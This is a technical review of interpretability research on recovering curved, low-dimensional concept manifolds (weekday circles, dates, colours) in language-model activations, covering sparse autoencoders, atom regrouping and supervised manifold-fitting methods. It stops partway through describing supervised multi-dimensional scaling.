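# Direct methods for recovering low-dimensional manifolds in neural network activations

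## Activations, directions and curved representations

Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network has learned by examining the numbers it computes. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one token of text (a word or a piece of a word) or one patch of an image. Researchers search these vectors for concepts, which are properties of the input that can vary, such as a year, a colour or the presence of a dog. The usual working assumption is that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the space of activations. This suits properties that are present to a greater or lesser degree, but it suits dates, colours and angles less well because their values often trace a curve or a curved surface. Several methods, most of them from 2026, are designed to recover that shape from the activations.

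### One direction per concept

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores a concept as a direction, and the strength of the concept as the distance along it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote this as a weighted sum. If the concepts have values a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on for a given input, and directions v₁, v₂, v₃, the activation is

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

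The values may depend on the input in complicated ways, and only the map from values to activation has to be linear. Part of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Another argument is that a typical layer applies a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with one dot product.

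*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims in the hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activation is the weighted sum above. Linear accessibility means that each concept has a fixed vector, called a linear probe, whose dot product with the activation gives the concept's value. Linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility when directions overlap, as they must if a layer holds many concepts.

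### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get around this limit through superposition, in which the vectors of more concepts than the space has dimensions are added together, with some interference between them. This works because concepts are sparse, meaning that any one input involves few of them.

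*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example. Three concepts are represented by unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is active, with value 1, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two errors and makes the readout exact. But if all three concepts are equally active, the vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if no concept were active.

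How accurately a value can be recovered therefore depends on the decoder as well as the directions. The usual measure is R², the share of variance that a reconstruction or prediction explains, with 1 being perfect. When two independent, equally rare concepts point opposite ways along a single line, Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear decoder can exceed an R² of 1/2 for either, while a decoder with a ReLU approaches 1 as the concepts become rarer. Garg and colleagues prove a more general gap between linear and nonlinear decoders. With m concepts of which at most k are active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while a linear one needs roughly k² log(m/k). Even with a linear decoder, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when k is fixed.

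The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool for undoing superposition when nobody has listed the concepts beforehand. It is a small network in its own right, which researchers train on a large sample of activations from one layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is an atom, one direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the dictionary usually holds many more atoms than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts both maps to minimise

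‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and R(z) penalises active coefficients, for instance by adding them up. The number λ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for a sparser code. In the TopK variant a hard rule replaces the penalty: the encoder keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. Dictionaries can become very large. Shi and colleagues cite one with 34 million atoms for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever became active, and they warn against taking such widths as counts of the model's concepts.

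An SAE is a featurizer, a learned method that decomposes activations into parts meant to be interpretable. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) treats any featurizer as a hypothesis about how the activations were produced. The SAE's hypothesis is that each activation is a weighted sum of single directions, so any flaw in that hypothesis is also a flaw in the SAE.

### The weekday circle

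The best-known counterexample is the circular representation of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) kept the idea that activations are sparse sums but questioned whether each term has to be one-dimensional. They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, using SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most. In both models, one group produced a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity, and the radius varied with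 it, so the full shape resembles a cone.

Engels and colleagues distinguished a circle from two ordinary directions plotted together by defining when a many-dimensional representation reduces to simpler ones. It reduces if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or that never occur together, as with separate indicators for breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition because, however the axes are rotated, a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, and most points have both coordinates well away from zero. Real data satisfy these definitions only to a degree, so the team scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 atoms on both criteria. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

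They also tested whether models use the circle. On 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a unit circle, swapped in the point for a different day, and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the output towards the correct answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points at other angles and radii in Mistral, they found that the angle encoded the day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so finding a shape in a model does not show that the model can compute with it.

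It is more doubtful that the circle is a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and took this as a sign that the model places intermediate times between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small, at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. They then tried steering, which means editing a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When they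 moved the activation steadily round the ring at an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and jumped between days.

This is good evidence that the model treats the week as seven states arranged in a circle. It is weaker evidence about other concepts, because a week has only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for later work. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

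### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

A concept manifold is the curved, low-dimensional set of points that a concept's values trace in activation space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, because an angle is enough to locate a point on it, and span dimension two, because it fits in a plane but not on a line.

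The two numbers can lie much further apart. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gave Llama 2 7B the names of songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and fitted a curve to the activations, using the release date t as the only coordinate. The first five terms of the fit have the form

φ(t) = f₁(t)u₁ + f₂(t)u₂ + f₃(t)u₃ + f₄(t)u₄ + f₅(t)u₅

where u₁ to u₅ are fixed, independent directions and f₁ to f₅ are different wavy functions of the date. One number still locates a point, so the intrinsic dimension is one. None of the five functions is a combination of the others, though, so the curve bends through five dimensions and no four-dimensional subspace can hold it. For places in the United States, which need two coordinates, Modell examined 32 such functions.

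A manifold's span dimension determines how much of the activation space it takes up. If 50 manifolds with a span dimension of two are active at once in a 1,000-dimensional space, they need only 100 dimensions in total, and their subspaces can avoid overlapping. With a span dimension of 30, they would need 1,500, so some subspaces would have to overlap. Fel and colleagues expect training to keep spans small for this reason. They also point out that a small span is a stronger assumption than a small intrinsic dimension, which matters for any method that searches for subspaces.

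### Why a curve suits a linear readout

Bending a representation lets a network read more information from it with linear maps. If the days of the week lay along a straight line from Monday to Sunday, a linear probe would return a number that rises or falls steadily through the week, and no threshold on that number could separate Wednesday from the days on both sides of it. If the days are instead spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, a probe pointed at Wednesday returns 1 for Wednesday, about 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and a negative number for the other four days, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday.

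Modell's curve shows the general rule. Taking the dot product of a probe w with φ(t) gives

w·φ(t) = (w·u₁)f₁(t) + … + (w·u₅)f₅(t)

so a linear probe can read out any weighted combination of the five functions, where a straight line would offer only the date itself, rescaled. After rotating the functions into a form that is easier to interpret, Modell found that linear probes can roughly tell the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s apart.

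Much of the argument over whether such shapes refute the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three senses: linear probes can read concepts, adding vectors can steer the output, and activations are sums of concept directions. Curved manifolds are compatible with the first sense, and with the third if a concept may use several directions. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. The circles challenge the strong version of the hypothesis, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines as the claim that all or nearly all features are single directions, but not the weak version, which claims only that some are.

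### Adding manifolds together

An activation carries many concepts at once, so an account of manifolds also needs a rule for combining them. Bhalla and colleagues use an additive mixture of manifolds. Let M₁, M₂, …, Mₙ be all the manifolds in the model, and let S be the small set of them that is active on a given input. Then

x = Σ pᵢ, summed over the i in S, where pᵢ is a point on Mᵢ

The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, the set of points aᵢvᵢ with vᵢ a fixed direction and aᵢ ≥ 0. Each pᵢ then equals aᵢvᵢ, and the formula becomes x = Σ aᵢvᵢ, the earlier weighted sum without the inactive concepts. A circle of radius r in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors v and v′ instead contributes r cos θ v + r sin θ v′, where the angle θ determines both coefficients. In this more general setting, superposition occurs when the dimensions of the spans of all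 n manifolds add up to more than d.

Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model because it lets them reason exactly, and do not assert that networks obey it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention, and in practice use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations appear to lie. In mathematics, a smooth manifold must look, close up, like a gently bent piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space at every point. They take that strict definition as a working assumption and leave open whether real activations meet it. Based on the evidence of Gupta and colleagues, the seven tight clusters of activations for the days of the week probably do not meet it.

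SAEs tend to tile a manifold with many atoms, each active on only part of it, so recovering the whole shape requires regrouping the atoms afterwards, as Engels and colleagues did. A direct method finds the manifold, or the subspace that contains it, as part of the fit itself. Supervised probes such as Modell's start from labelled values of a concept chosen in advance. Block-sparse featurizers need no labels. They replace each single atom with a block, a group of directions that switch on or off together and span a small subspace. Mixtures of local regions divide activation space into neighbourhoods and give each one its own small set of coordinates. Autoencoders with nonlinear latents build the curvature into the code.

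## What sparse autoencoders do to a curved representation

An SAE can reconstruct a curved representation accurately even though no single part of its code corresponds to the curve. Each atom can only contribute points along a ray, and the training objective favours codes with few active atoms. How well a manifold can be recovered by regrouping atoms depends on how training has distributed it among them.

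### Rebuilding a circle from rays

Take a circle of radius one and an SAE that may use only one atom for each point. If the angle between the atom and the point is δ, the closest the atom's ray comes to the point is a distance of sin δ. Keeping the error within 5% of the radius therefore requires an angle of at most 0.05002 radians, or about 2.9 degrees. With N evenly spaced atoms, the worst-placed points lie halfway between two neighbours, at an angle of π/N from each, so

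π/N ≤ 0.05002, which gives N ≥ 62.8

and the SAE needs 63 atoms. An error of 1% would take 315. The two signed coordinates cos θ and sin θ, by contrast, describe every point exactly. For spheres of higher dimension, the number of atoms needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

The ReLU is part of the reason so many atoms are needed, because it rules out negative coefficients. If coefficients could be negative, each atom would cover a whole line and could represent two opposite arcs of the circle, so 32 atoms would be enough. The restriction still matters when several atoms can be active. Fel and colleagues point out that non-negative coefficients confine the combinations of a group of directions to a cone. Two perpendicular atoms reach only a quarter of their plane, and covering all of it takes at least three atoms, or four if each axis gets one atom in each direction.

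The SAE can get around this with its constant offset c. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with just two atoms on points from a circle, it used the offset to shift the circle and kept both atoms active on every point. With perpendicular atoms and an offset of (−1, −1), for instance, the coefficients are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. This works for a circle on its own, but in a real layer the decoder adds the same offset to every activation, so the two atoms would have to stay active to cancel it even when the concept was absent.

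Four atoms can rebuild the circle exactly, but adding more lowers the sparsity penalty. With four atoms along the axes, the coefficients for a point at angle θ add up to |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π, or about 1.27. With many atoms, one of them points almost straight at each point, and the sum falls towards 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of increasing size on a circle and found that the total loss kept falling slightly as atoms covered shorter arcs, levelling off only after dozens of atoms. The atoms have no natural positions, because rotating them all by the same angle gives an equally good solution.

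### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues define what it would mean for an SAE to represent a manifold well. An SAE captures a manifold M to precision ε if there is one fixed set S of atoms, no larger than M's span dimension, such that

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on M, summed over the i in S

where Dᵢ is the i-th atom and zᵢ(x) its coefficient. The set has to be small, and the same set has to serve the whole manifold. The 63-atom code fails on both counts.

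They also prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms, so that a small μ means that all the atoms are close to perpendicular. Suppose that M has span dimension k, that some k atoms span its subspace exactly, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE reconstructs M with an error of at most λ, then orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised sparse coding procedure, captures M to a precision proportional to λ using the same atoms. The procedure adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. The proof relies on the fact that atoms this close to perpendicular cannot substitute for one another, so a code that reconstructs M well can put only a small weight, of order λ, on atoms outside the right set.

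The condition is strict. For a circle, k is 2, and the dot product of every pair of atoms must be below 1/3 in absolute value, so atoms must be more than 70 degrees apart. For k = 5 the limit is 1/9, or about 84 degrees. Neighbouring atoms in the 63-atom code are less than 6 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.995. Pairs of opposite atoms, which non-negativity encourages, also violate the condition because their dot product is −1. The procedure in the proof also allows negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder cannot produce. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable dictionary can capture a manifold, but not that training will find one.

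Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways sparse autoencoders fall short, both forms of tiling. In shattering, each atom covers its own patch of the manifold with little overlap, so moving along the manifold switches one atom off and the next one on. The number of atoms then depends on the manifold's size, regardless of its span dimension. In dilution, several atoms fire at every point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, but no small set of atoms accounts for the whole manifold.

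To see when each regime occurs, they built synthetic activations from known manifolds. They used six variants each of eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, and placed the 48 manifolds at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on two million of these activations, varying the number of atoms allowed to be active from 3 to 25.

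Their score, restricted R², directly tests whether an SAE meets the definition of capture. For each manifold, they picked the atom whose direction explained the most of the manifold's true contribution, then the atom that explained the most of the remainder, and so on. They set the coefficients of all other atoms to zero and measured how much of the contribution the chosen atoms could rebuild. If the score is near 1 when the number of chosen atoms equals the span dimension, the SAE has captured the manifold.

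The score was highest with about four active atoms and fell with fewer or more. With fewer active atoms, unrelated groups of atoms shared each manifold, and with many more, redundant atoms fired at every point and lost their specificity. Even four atoms must be a compromise, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, more than four atoms can reproduce exactly. The benchmark also doesn't quite require superposition, since the spans of all 48 manifolds add up to roughly 126 dimensions and 128 are available. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, the best-matching unit of a TopK SAE explained only about 53% of a manifold's variance on average, compared with 93% to 97% for block-sparse methods.

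A badly chosen number of active atoms can harm an SAE even when no concept is curved. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a synthetic experiment in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 ordinary directions with 20 active atoms, but 23.4% with 50. Curvature makes the number harder to choose because each manifold needs several atoms at once, and how many it needs varies between manifolds.

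### Real concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five common designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 8 or 16 times as many atoms as the activations have dimensions, and the sparsity settings mostly allowed 64, 128 or 256 active atoms. They filled in templates such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" to obtain concepts with known values, and recorded the activation at the last token.

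On average across these concepts and SAE designs, restricted R² kept rising as more atoms were included and levelled off only well beyond the manifolds' span dimensions. The SAEs had not captured the manifolds compactly, and the overlap between atoms suggested dilution. Plotting each atom's activation against the concept's value gave what neuroscientists call a tuning curve, which shows the range of values the atom responds to. Most SAEs had some atoms that followed the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For temperature, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the manifold and an atom for extreme heat at the other. The labels are accurate, but they don't show that the two atoms belong to the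 same scale.

The SAE's output approximately preserves the manifold's geometry. If every reconstruction lies within ε of its original, the distance between any two points changes by at most 2ε, so a circle remains a circle to within that error. The guarantee is weaker for a real SAE because its R² is an average over all kinds of text. Most of the SAEs in the study explained between 84% and 89% of the variance, but a manifold that accounts for little of the variance could be badly distorted without lowering that figure much.

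A comparison between SAEs supports the view that they preserve the geometry but differ in how they divide it up. Bhalla and colleagues matched the atoms of different SAEs, first by direction and then by activation. The directions agreed only weakly, and the activations on random text did not agree much better. On points from a particular manifold, however, the activations agreed strongly. The SAEs had divided the manifold into different pieces that together gave similar coordinates.

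They use this picture to explain three common complaints about SAEs. The first is that training twice on the same data gives different atoms, as expected if many tilings of a manifold are equally good. The second is that steering with a single atom is often weak or erratic. An atom is a straight direction, so adding it pushes the activation off a curved manifold instead of along it. For example, a push of length one along the tangent from a point on the unit circle ends at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. The third is that automatic labels for atoms are poor or misleading, and an atom that covers a fragment of a manifold may have no sensible description on its own. The comparison between SAEs is relevant to the first explanation. The other two are plausible, but they did not test whether accounting for manifolds solves the problems.

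### How much of a dictionary a manifold can absorb

Tiling may also cost an SAE other concepts. Every atom that refines a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer concept, and Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes serious. In their model, training amounts to deciding how many of the N atoms to give each concept. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ atoms, the expected loss is

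Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where Lᵢ is the loss on that concept alone. This assumes that every atom serves only one concept and that the concepts' subspaces are perpendicular, neither of which holds exactly in practice.

If every concept is simply present or absent, one atom is enough for each, and a larger SAE just works its way down the list from common concepts to rare ones. For a manifold, the loss may instead keep falling with every extra atom. Michaud and colleagues let it fall as n^(−β), and let the i-th most common concept occur with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). One more atom for concept i then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). In the best allocation this gain is the same for every concept, which gives

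nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The outcome depends on whether α or β is larger. If β is larger, the benefit of adding atoms to a manifold shrinks quickly, and the number of concepts with at least one atom grows in proportion to N. If α is larger, that number grows only as N^(1/γ), so the ratio of concepts to atoms falls towards zero as the SAE gets bigger. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many concepts. A single manifold can cause this problem. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold with β far below α and all the others were either present or absent, and an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million concepts.

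Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether this happens in real SAEs, because they know neither exponent. To estimate α, they ranked atoms from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which the exponent is −(1+α), because these values would make α negative. They also made an estimate they call highly speculative, based on the rate at which language models improve with size, and got 0.07 to 0.34.

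To estimate β, they trained SAEs on points from single spheres. When all the points lay at the same distance from the origin, the loss on six- to eight-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with a β of about 0.05, which is low enough to cause trouble under any of their estimates of α. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This is probably because a ReLU atom fires when its input exceeds a fixed threshold. At a fixed radius, the atom fires only on a patch of fixed size, but at larger radii the patch widens and overlaps those of neighbouring atoms.

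Because the weekday circle and similar representations vary in radius, Michaud and colleagues regard this result as the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice. If many atoms crowded onto one manifold, each would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, but they found few such atoms in Gemma Scope. In the exceptions they examined, the near-identical neighbour never fired. Atoms in SAEs trained on the image model InceptionV1 had more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

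Manifolds probably do not use up most of a dictionary. Dilution is a separate problem. An SAE with 32,768 atoms can spread a manifold over several dozen of them, using very little of its capacity, but nobody reading the atoms one by one would find the manifold.

### Regrouping atoms by direction

The earliest of the regrouping methods discussed here relies on atoms for the same manifold pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues argued that the sparsity penalty makes an SAE cover a two-dimensional shape with many atoms, and that these end up close together. Their procedure has four steps:

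1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of atoms, which for vectors of length one is their dot product.
2. Cluster the atoms by similarity. For GPT-2, they used spectral clustering, which divides a network of similarities where its links are weakest, to sort about 25,000 atoms into 1,000 groups. For Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 atoms, they linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and took each connected set of atoms as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups.
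3. For each group, run the SAE on many activations with all other atoms set to zero, and skip the activations on which no atom in the group fires.
4. Examine the rebuilt points along their principal components, by eye or with the statistical tests for shapes that do not reduce to simpler parts.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, the procedure recovered both almost exactly, but each point lay on only one circle, so the method never had to separate a sum of points from both. In the language models, it produced the calendar circles. In Mistral's circles, tokens for "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lay between December and January, although nobody had specified these positions.

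The team found few clear cases after looking at about 500 of the GPT-2 groups and 2,000 of the Mistral groups, and reported no others in Mistral. They could not tell whether other manifolds had more than two dimensions, whether the clustering missed them, whether they had failed to recognise them, or whether few existed. The results also depend on the similarity threshold, which merges all the atoms into one group if it is too low and leaves each atom on its own if it is too high. At a threshold of 0.5, the atoms of a circle can be linked into one group only if neighbouring atoms are no more than 60 degrees apart, which takes at least six evenly spaced atoms. If an SAE represents a circle with only four atoms at right angles, the clustering would not group them together.

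Bhalla and colleagues object to the method because atoms that capture a manifold may be nearly perpendicular, and atoms that cover adjacent, non-overlapping parts of it need not point in similar directions. They propose grouping atoms by when they fire.

### Regrouping atoms by when they fire

Simply counting how often two atoms fire together can mislead. Some atoms fire on almost everything, and two atoms may coincide only because a third concept, such as the topic of the text, tends to bring both along. Bhalla and colleagues correct for this with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe interacting magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons. The method has five steps:

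1. Record each atom's state as sᵢ = 1 if it is active on an input and −1 if it is not, and discard the size of the coefficient.
2. Model the probability of a whole pattern of states as p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j tend to fire together once the states of all other atoms are known, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither affects the odds of the other.
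3. Estimate the couplings by fitting each atom's state to the states of the others. Fitting the full probability directly would require a sum over every possible pattern, and 512 atoms have 2⁵¹² of them.
4. Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks to collect strongly coupled atoms into groups.
5. Keep a group if a few principal components account for most of the variation in its coefficients, which suggests a low-dimensional shape.

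The method ignores the signs of couplings when it forms groups, because atoms that rarely fire together can still belong to the same group. For example, atoms for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token because they cover different parts of one manifold. After grouping, the signs help tell the regimes apart. Couplings within a group are mostly positive under capture and mostly negative under shattering. Dilution produces a mix of both, which blurs the boundaries between groups and makes the last step necessary.

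On the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds and the reconstructions reproduced all eight types of shape. This pattern was clearest when the SAE used roughly 8 to 16 active atoms and broke down when it used more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found one the team had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

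The evidence that firing patterns are a better guide than direction is weaker. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, the top three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. However, if they chose the atoms as in their other experiments, by repeatedly taking the one that explained the most of what remained, their method favoured atoms that point in different directions. A much simpler measure, the probability that one atom fires given that another does, worked about as well as the couplings. The test therefore supports using firing patterns but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to this simpler measure.

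Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping unreliable, mainly because many atoms respond to parts of several concepts (mixed selectivity). Such an atom links groups that should be separate, and no clustering rule can divide it between them. The Ising model also corrects only for influences that some atom represents, so a shared cause outside the dictionary can still create a coupling. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that when atoms are arranged into broad and specific concepts after training, both joint firing and similar directions can suggest spurious relations.

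Regrouping has the advantage of working on existing SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues described it as a workaround, but considered it the best option until featurizers treat geometric objects as their basic units. Goodfire also doubted that processing an SAE's directions after training was the most efficient approach, and said it was developing architectures to discover manifolds without labels.

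## Fitting a manifold to a concept chosen in advance

Researchers who know which concept they want to study can work without an SAE. They collect inputs with known values of the concept, such as sentences that mention different dates, and record an activation for each. They fit a curve or surface to the activations, using the values as labels. The main difficulty is that every activation also encodes other concepts. The methods differ in how they deal with this and in how much of the shape they assume beforehand.

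### Averaging the activations for each value

The simplest method has three steps:

1. Average the activations for each value of the concept, which gives one point per value.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these averages, and keep the few directions in which they vary most.
3. Join the averages with a smooth curve in the order of their labels.

In its *manifold steering* demonstration on a Llama model, Goodfire fitted a one-dimensional curve to the activations for the days of the week, which form seven clusters in a circle.

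To see when averaging isolates a concept, write the activation as x = φ(z) + η, where z is the concept's value, φ(z) is the corresponding point on the manifold, and η is the sum of the vectors for everything else in the input. Then

average of x for a given z = φ(z) + average of η for that z

If the other concepts vary independently of z, the last term is the same for every z. It moves the whole manifold without changing its shape, and subtracting the overall mean removes it. If they do not, the term changes with z and distorts the curve. Suppose that a set of dated works contains books, with vector b, and songs, with vector s, and that a share p(t) of the works from date t are songs. The averages are then

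φ(t) + b + p(t)(s − b)

If songs become more common over time, the fitted curve also moves along s − b, a direction that encodes the medium rather than the date. Collecting more works from the same source reduces sampling noise but does not reduce this bias.

The usual remedy is to put every value into the same set of sentences, but this cannot remove differences caused by the words themselves. "May" and "March" are also verbs, for example, so their activations might differ from those of other months for reasons unrelated to the calendar. Averaging also needs several examples of each value. For a continuous concept, researchers have to group nearby values, so they lose any detail within each group.

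The curve between the averages is an assumption, since a smooth closed curve can pass through any seven distinct points. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model uses the positions in between, and experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that it does not for weekdays. PCA can also produce smooth curves as artifacts.

### Distance along the manifold

A fitted curve shows the order of a concept's values, but it is less clear what the distances between them mean. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes an answer based on cosine similarity. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance d between any two. For dates of the year, distance is measured around a loop, so 31 December is one day from 1 January.

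Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. A loop of values must then produce a loop of vectors, and an interval must produce a curve with two ends. The second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on the distance between them, and falls as that distance grows:

φ(z)·φ(z′) = g(d²), where g(0) = 1 and g′(0) < 0

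The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product, so for small d

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2(1 − g(d²)) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Each short step along the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between concept values. Adding up many short steps gives the same ratio for whole paths, so distance along the manifold matches the concept's own distance apart from the choice of unit, even if g is unknown. Straight-line distance does not have this property. For example, opposite points on a circle of radius one are 2 apart in a straight line but π apart along the circle.

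Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the manifold with a neighbour graph. They linked each point to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that kept the graph connected, and measured the shortest path between points through the links. They tested this on colour names and dates of the year, using vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small.

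The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and the distance from 1900. Recent years lay further apart than early ones, so the distances did not match the number of years between them. The team then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation between the measured distances and those on the new scale reached 0.99. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is almost six times as wide as the gap between 1900 and 1901. For dates of the year, the correlation with ordinary calendar distance was 0.97. The evidence that hues form a circle was weak.

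The result for years is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. Some rescaling of the labels will match the distances along any curve perfectly, and the team chose this one after the obvious scale failed. The fit is still some evidence, because a logarithm with its constant set by the release date leaves little room for adjustment. But the same rule would also need to work for a model with a different release date.

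The graph does not separate the target concept from others. For the years, Modell and colleagues relied on SAE atoms that Engels and colleagues had already grouped. For the embeddings, they kept only the first few principal components, although the discarded ones often had clear structure too. A single noisy point between distant parts of a manifold can also create a shortcut in the graph, which makes the estimated distances far too small. Modell and colleagues say they often had to prune such links by hand.

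### Scoring candidate shapes

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) makes the comparison between possible geometries more systematic. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, presented it as a way to discover manifolds automatically. In the published version, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), they describe it as a test of shapes that the researcher proposes. The test has four steps:

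1. Define a candidate shape by a formula for the distance between any two labels. If the days of the year run from 0 to 1, then 1 January and 31 December are about 1 apart on a line but almost 0 apart on a circle.
2. Place one ideal point for each example so that the distances between points match the formula as closely as possible. Classical multi-dimensional scaling does this with an eigendecomposition.
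3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to the ideal points by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.
4. Apply W to activations left out of the fit, and compute the stress

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ², summed over pairs of examples

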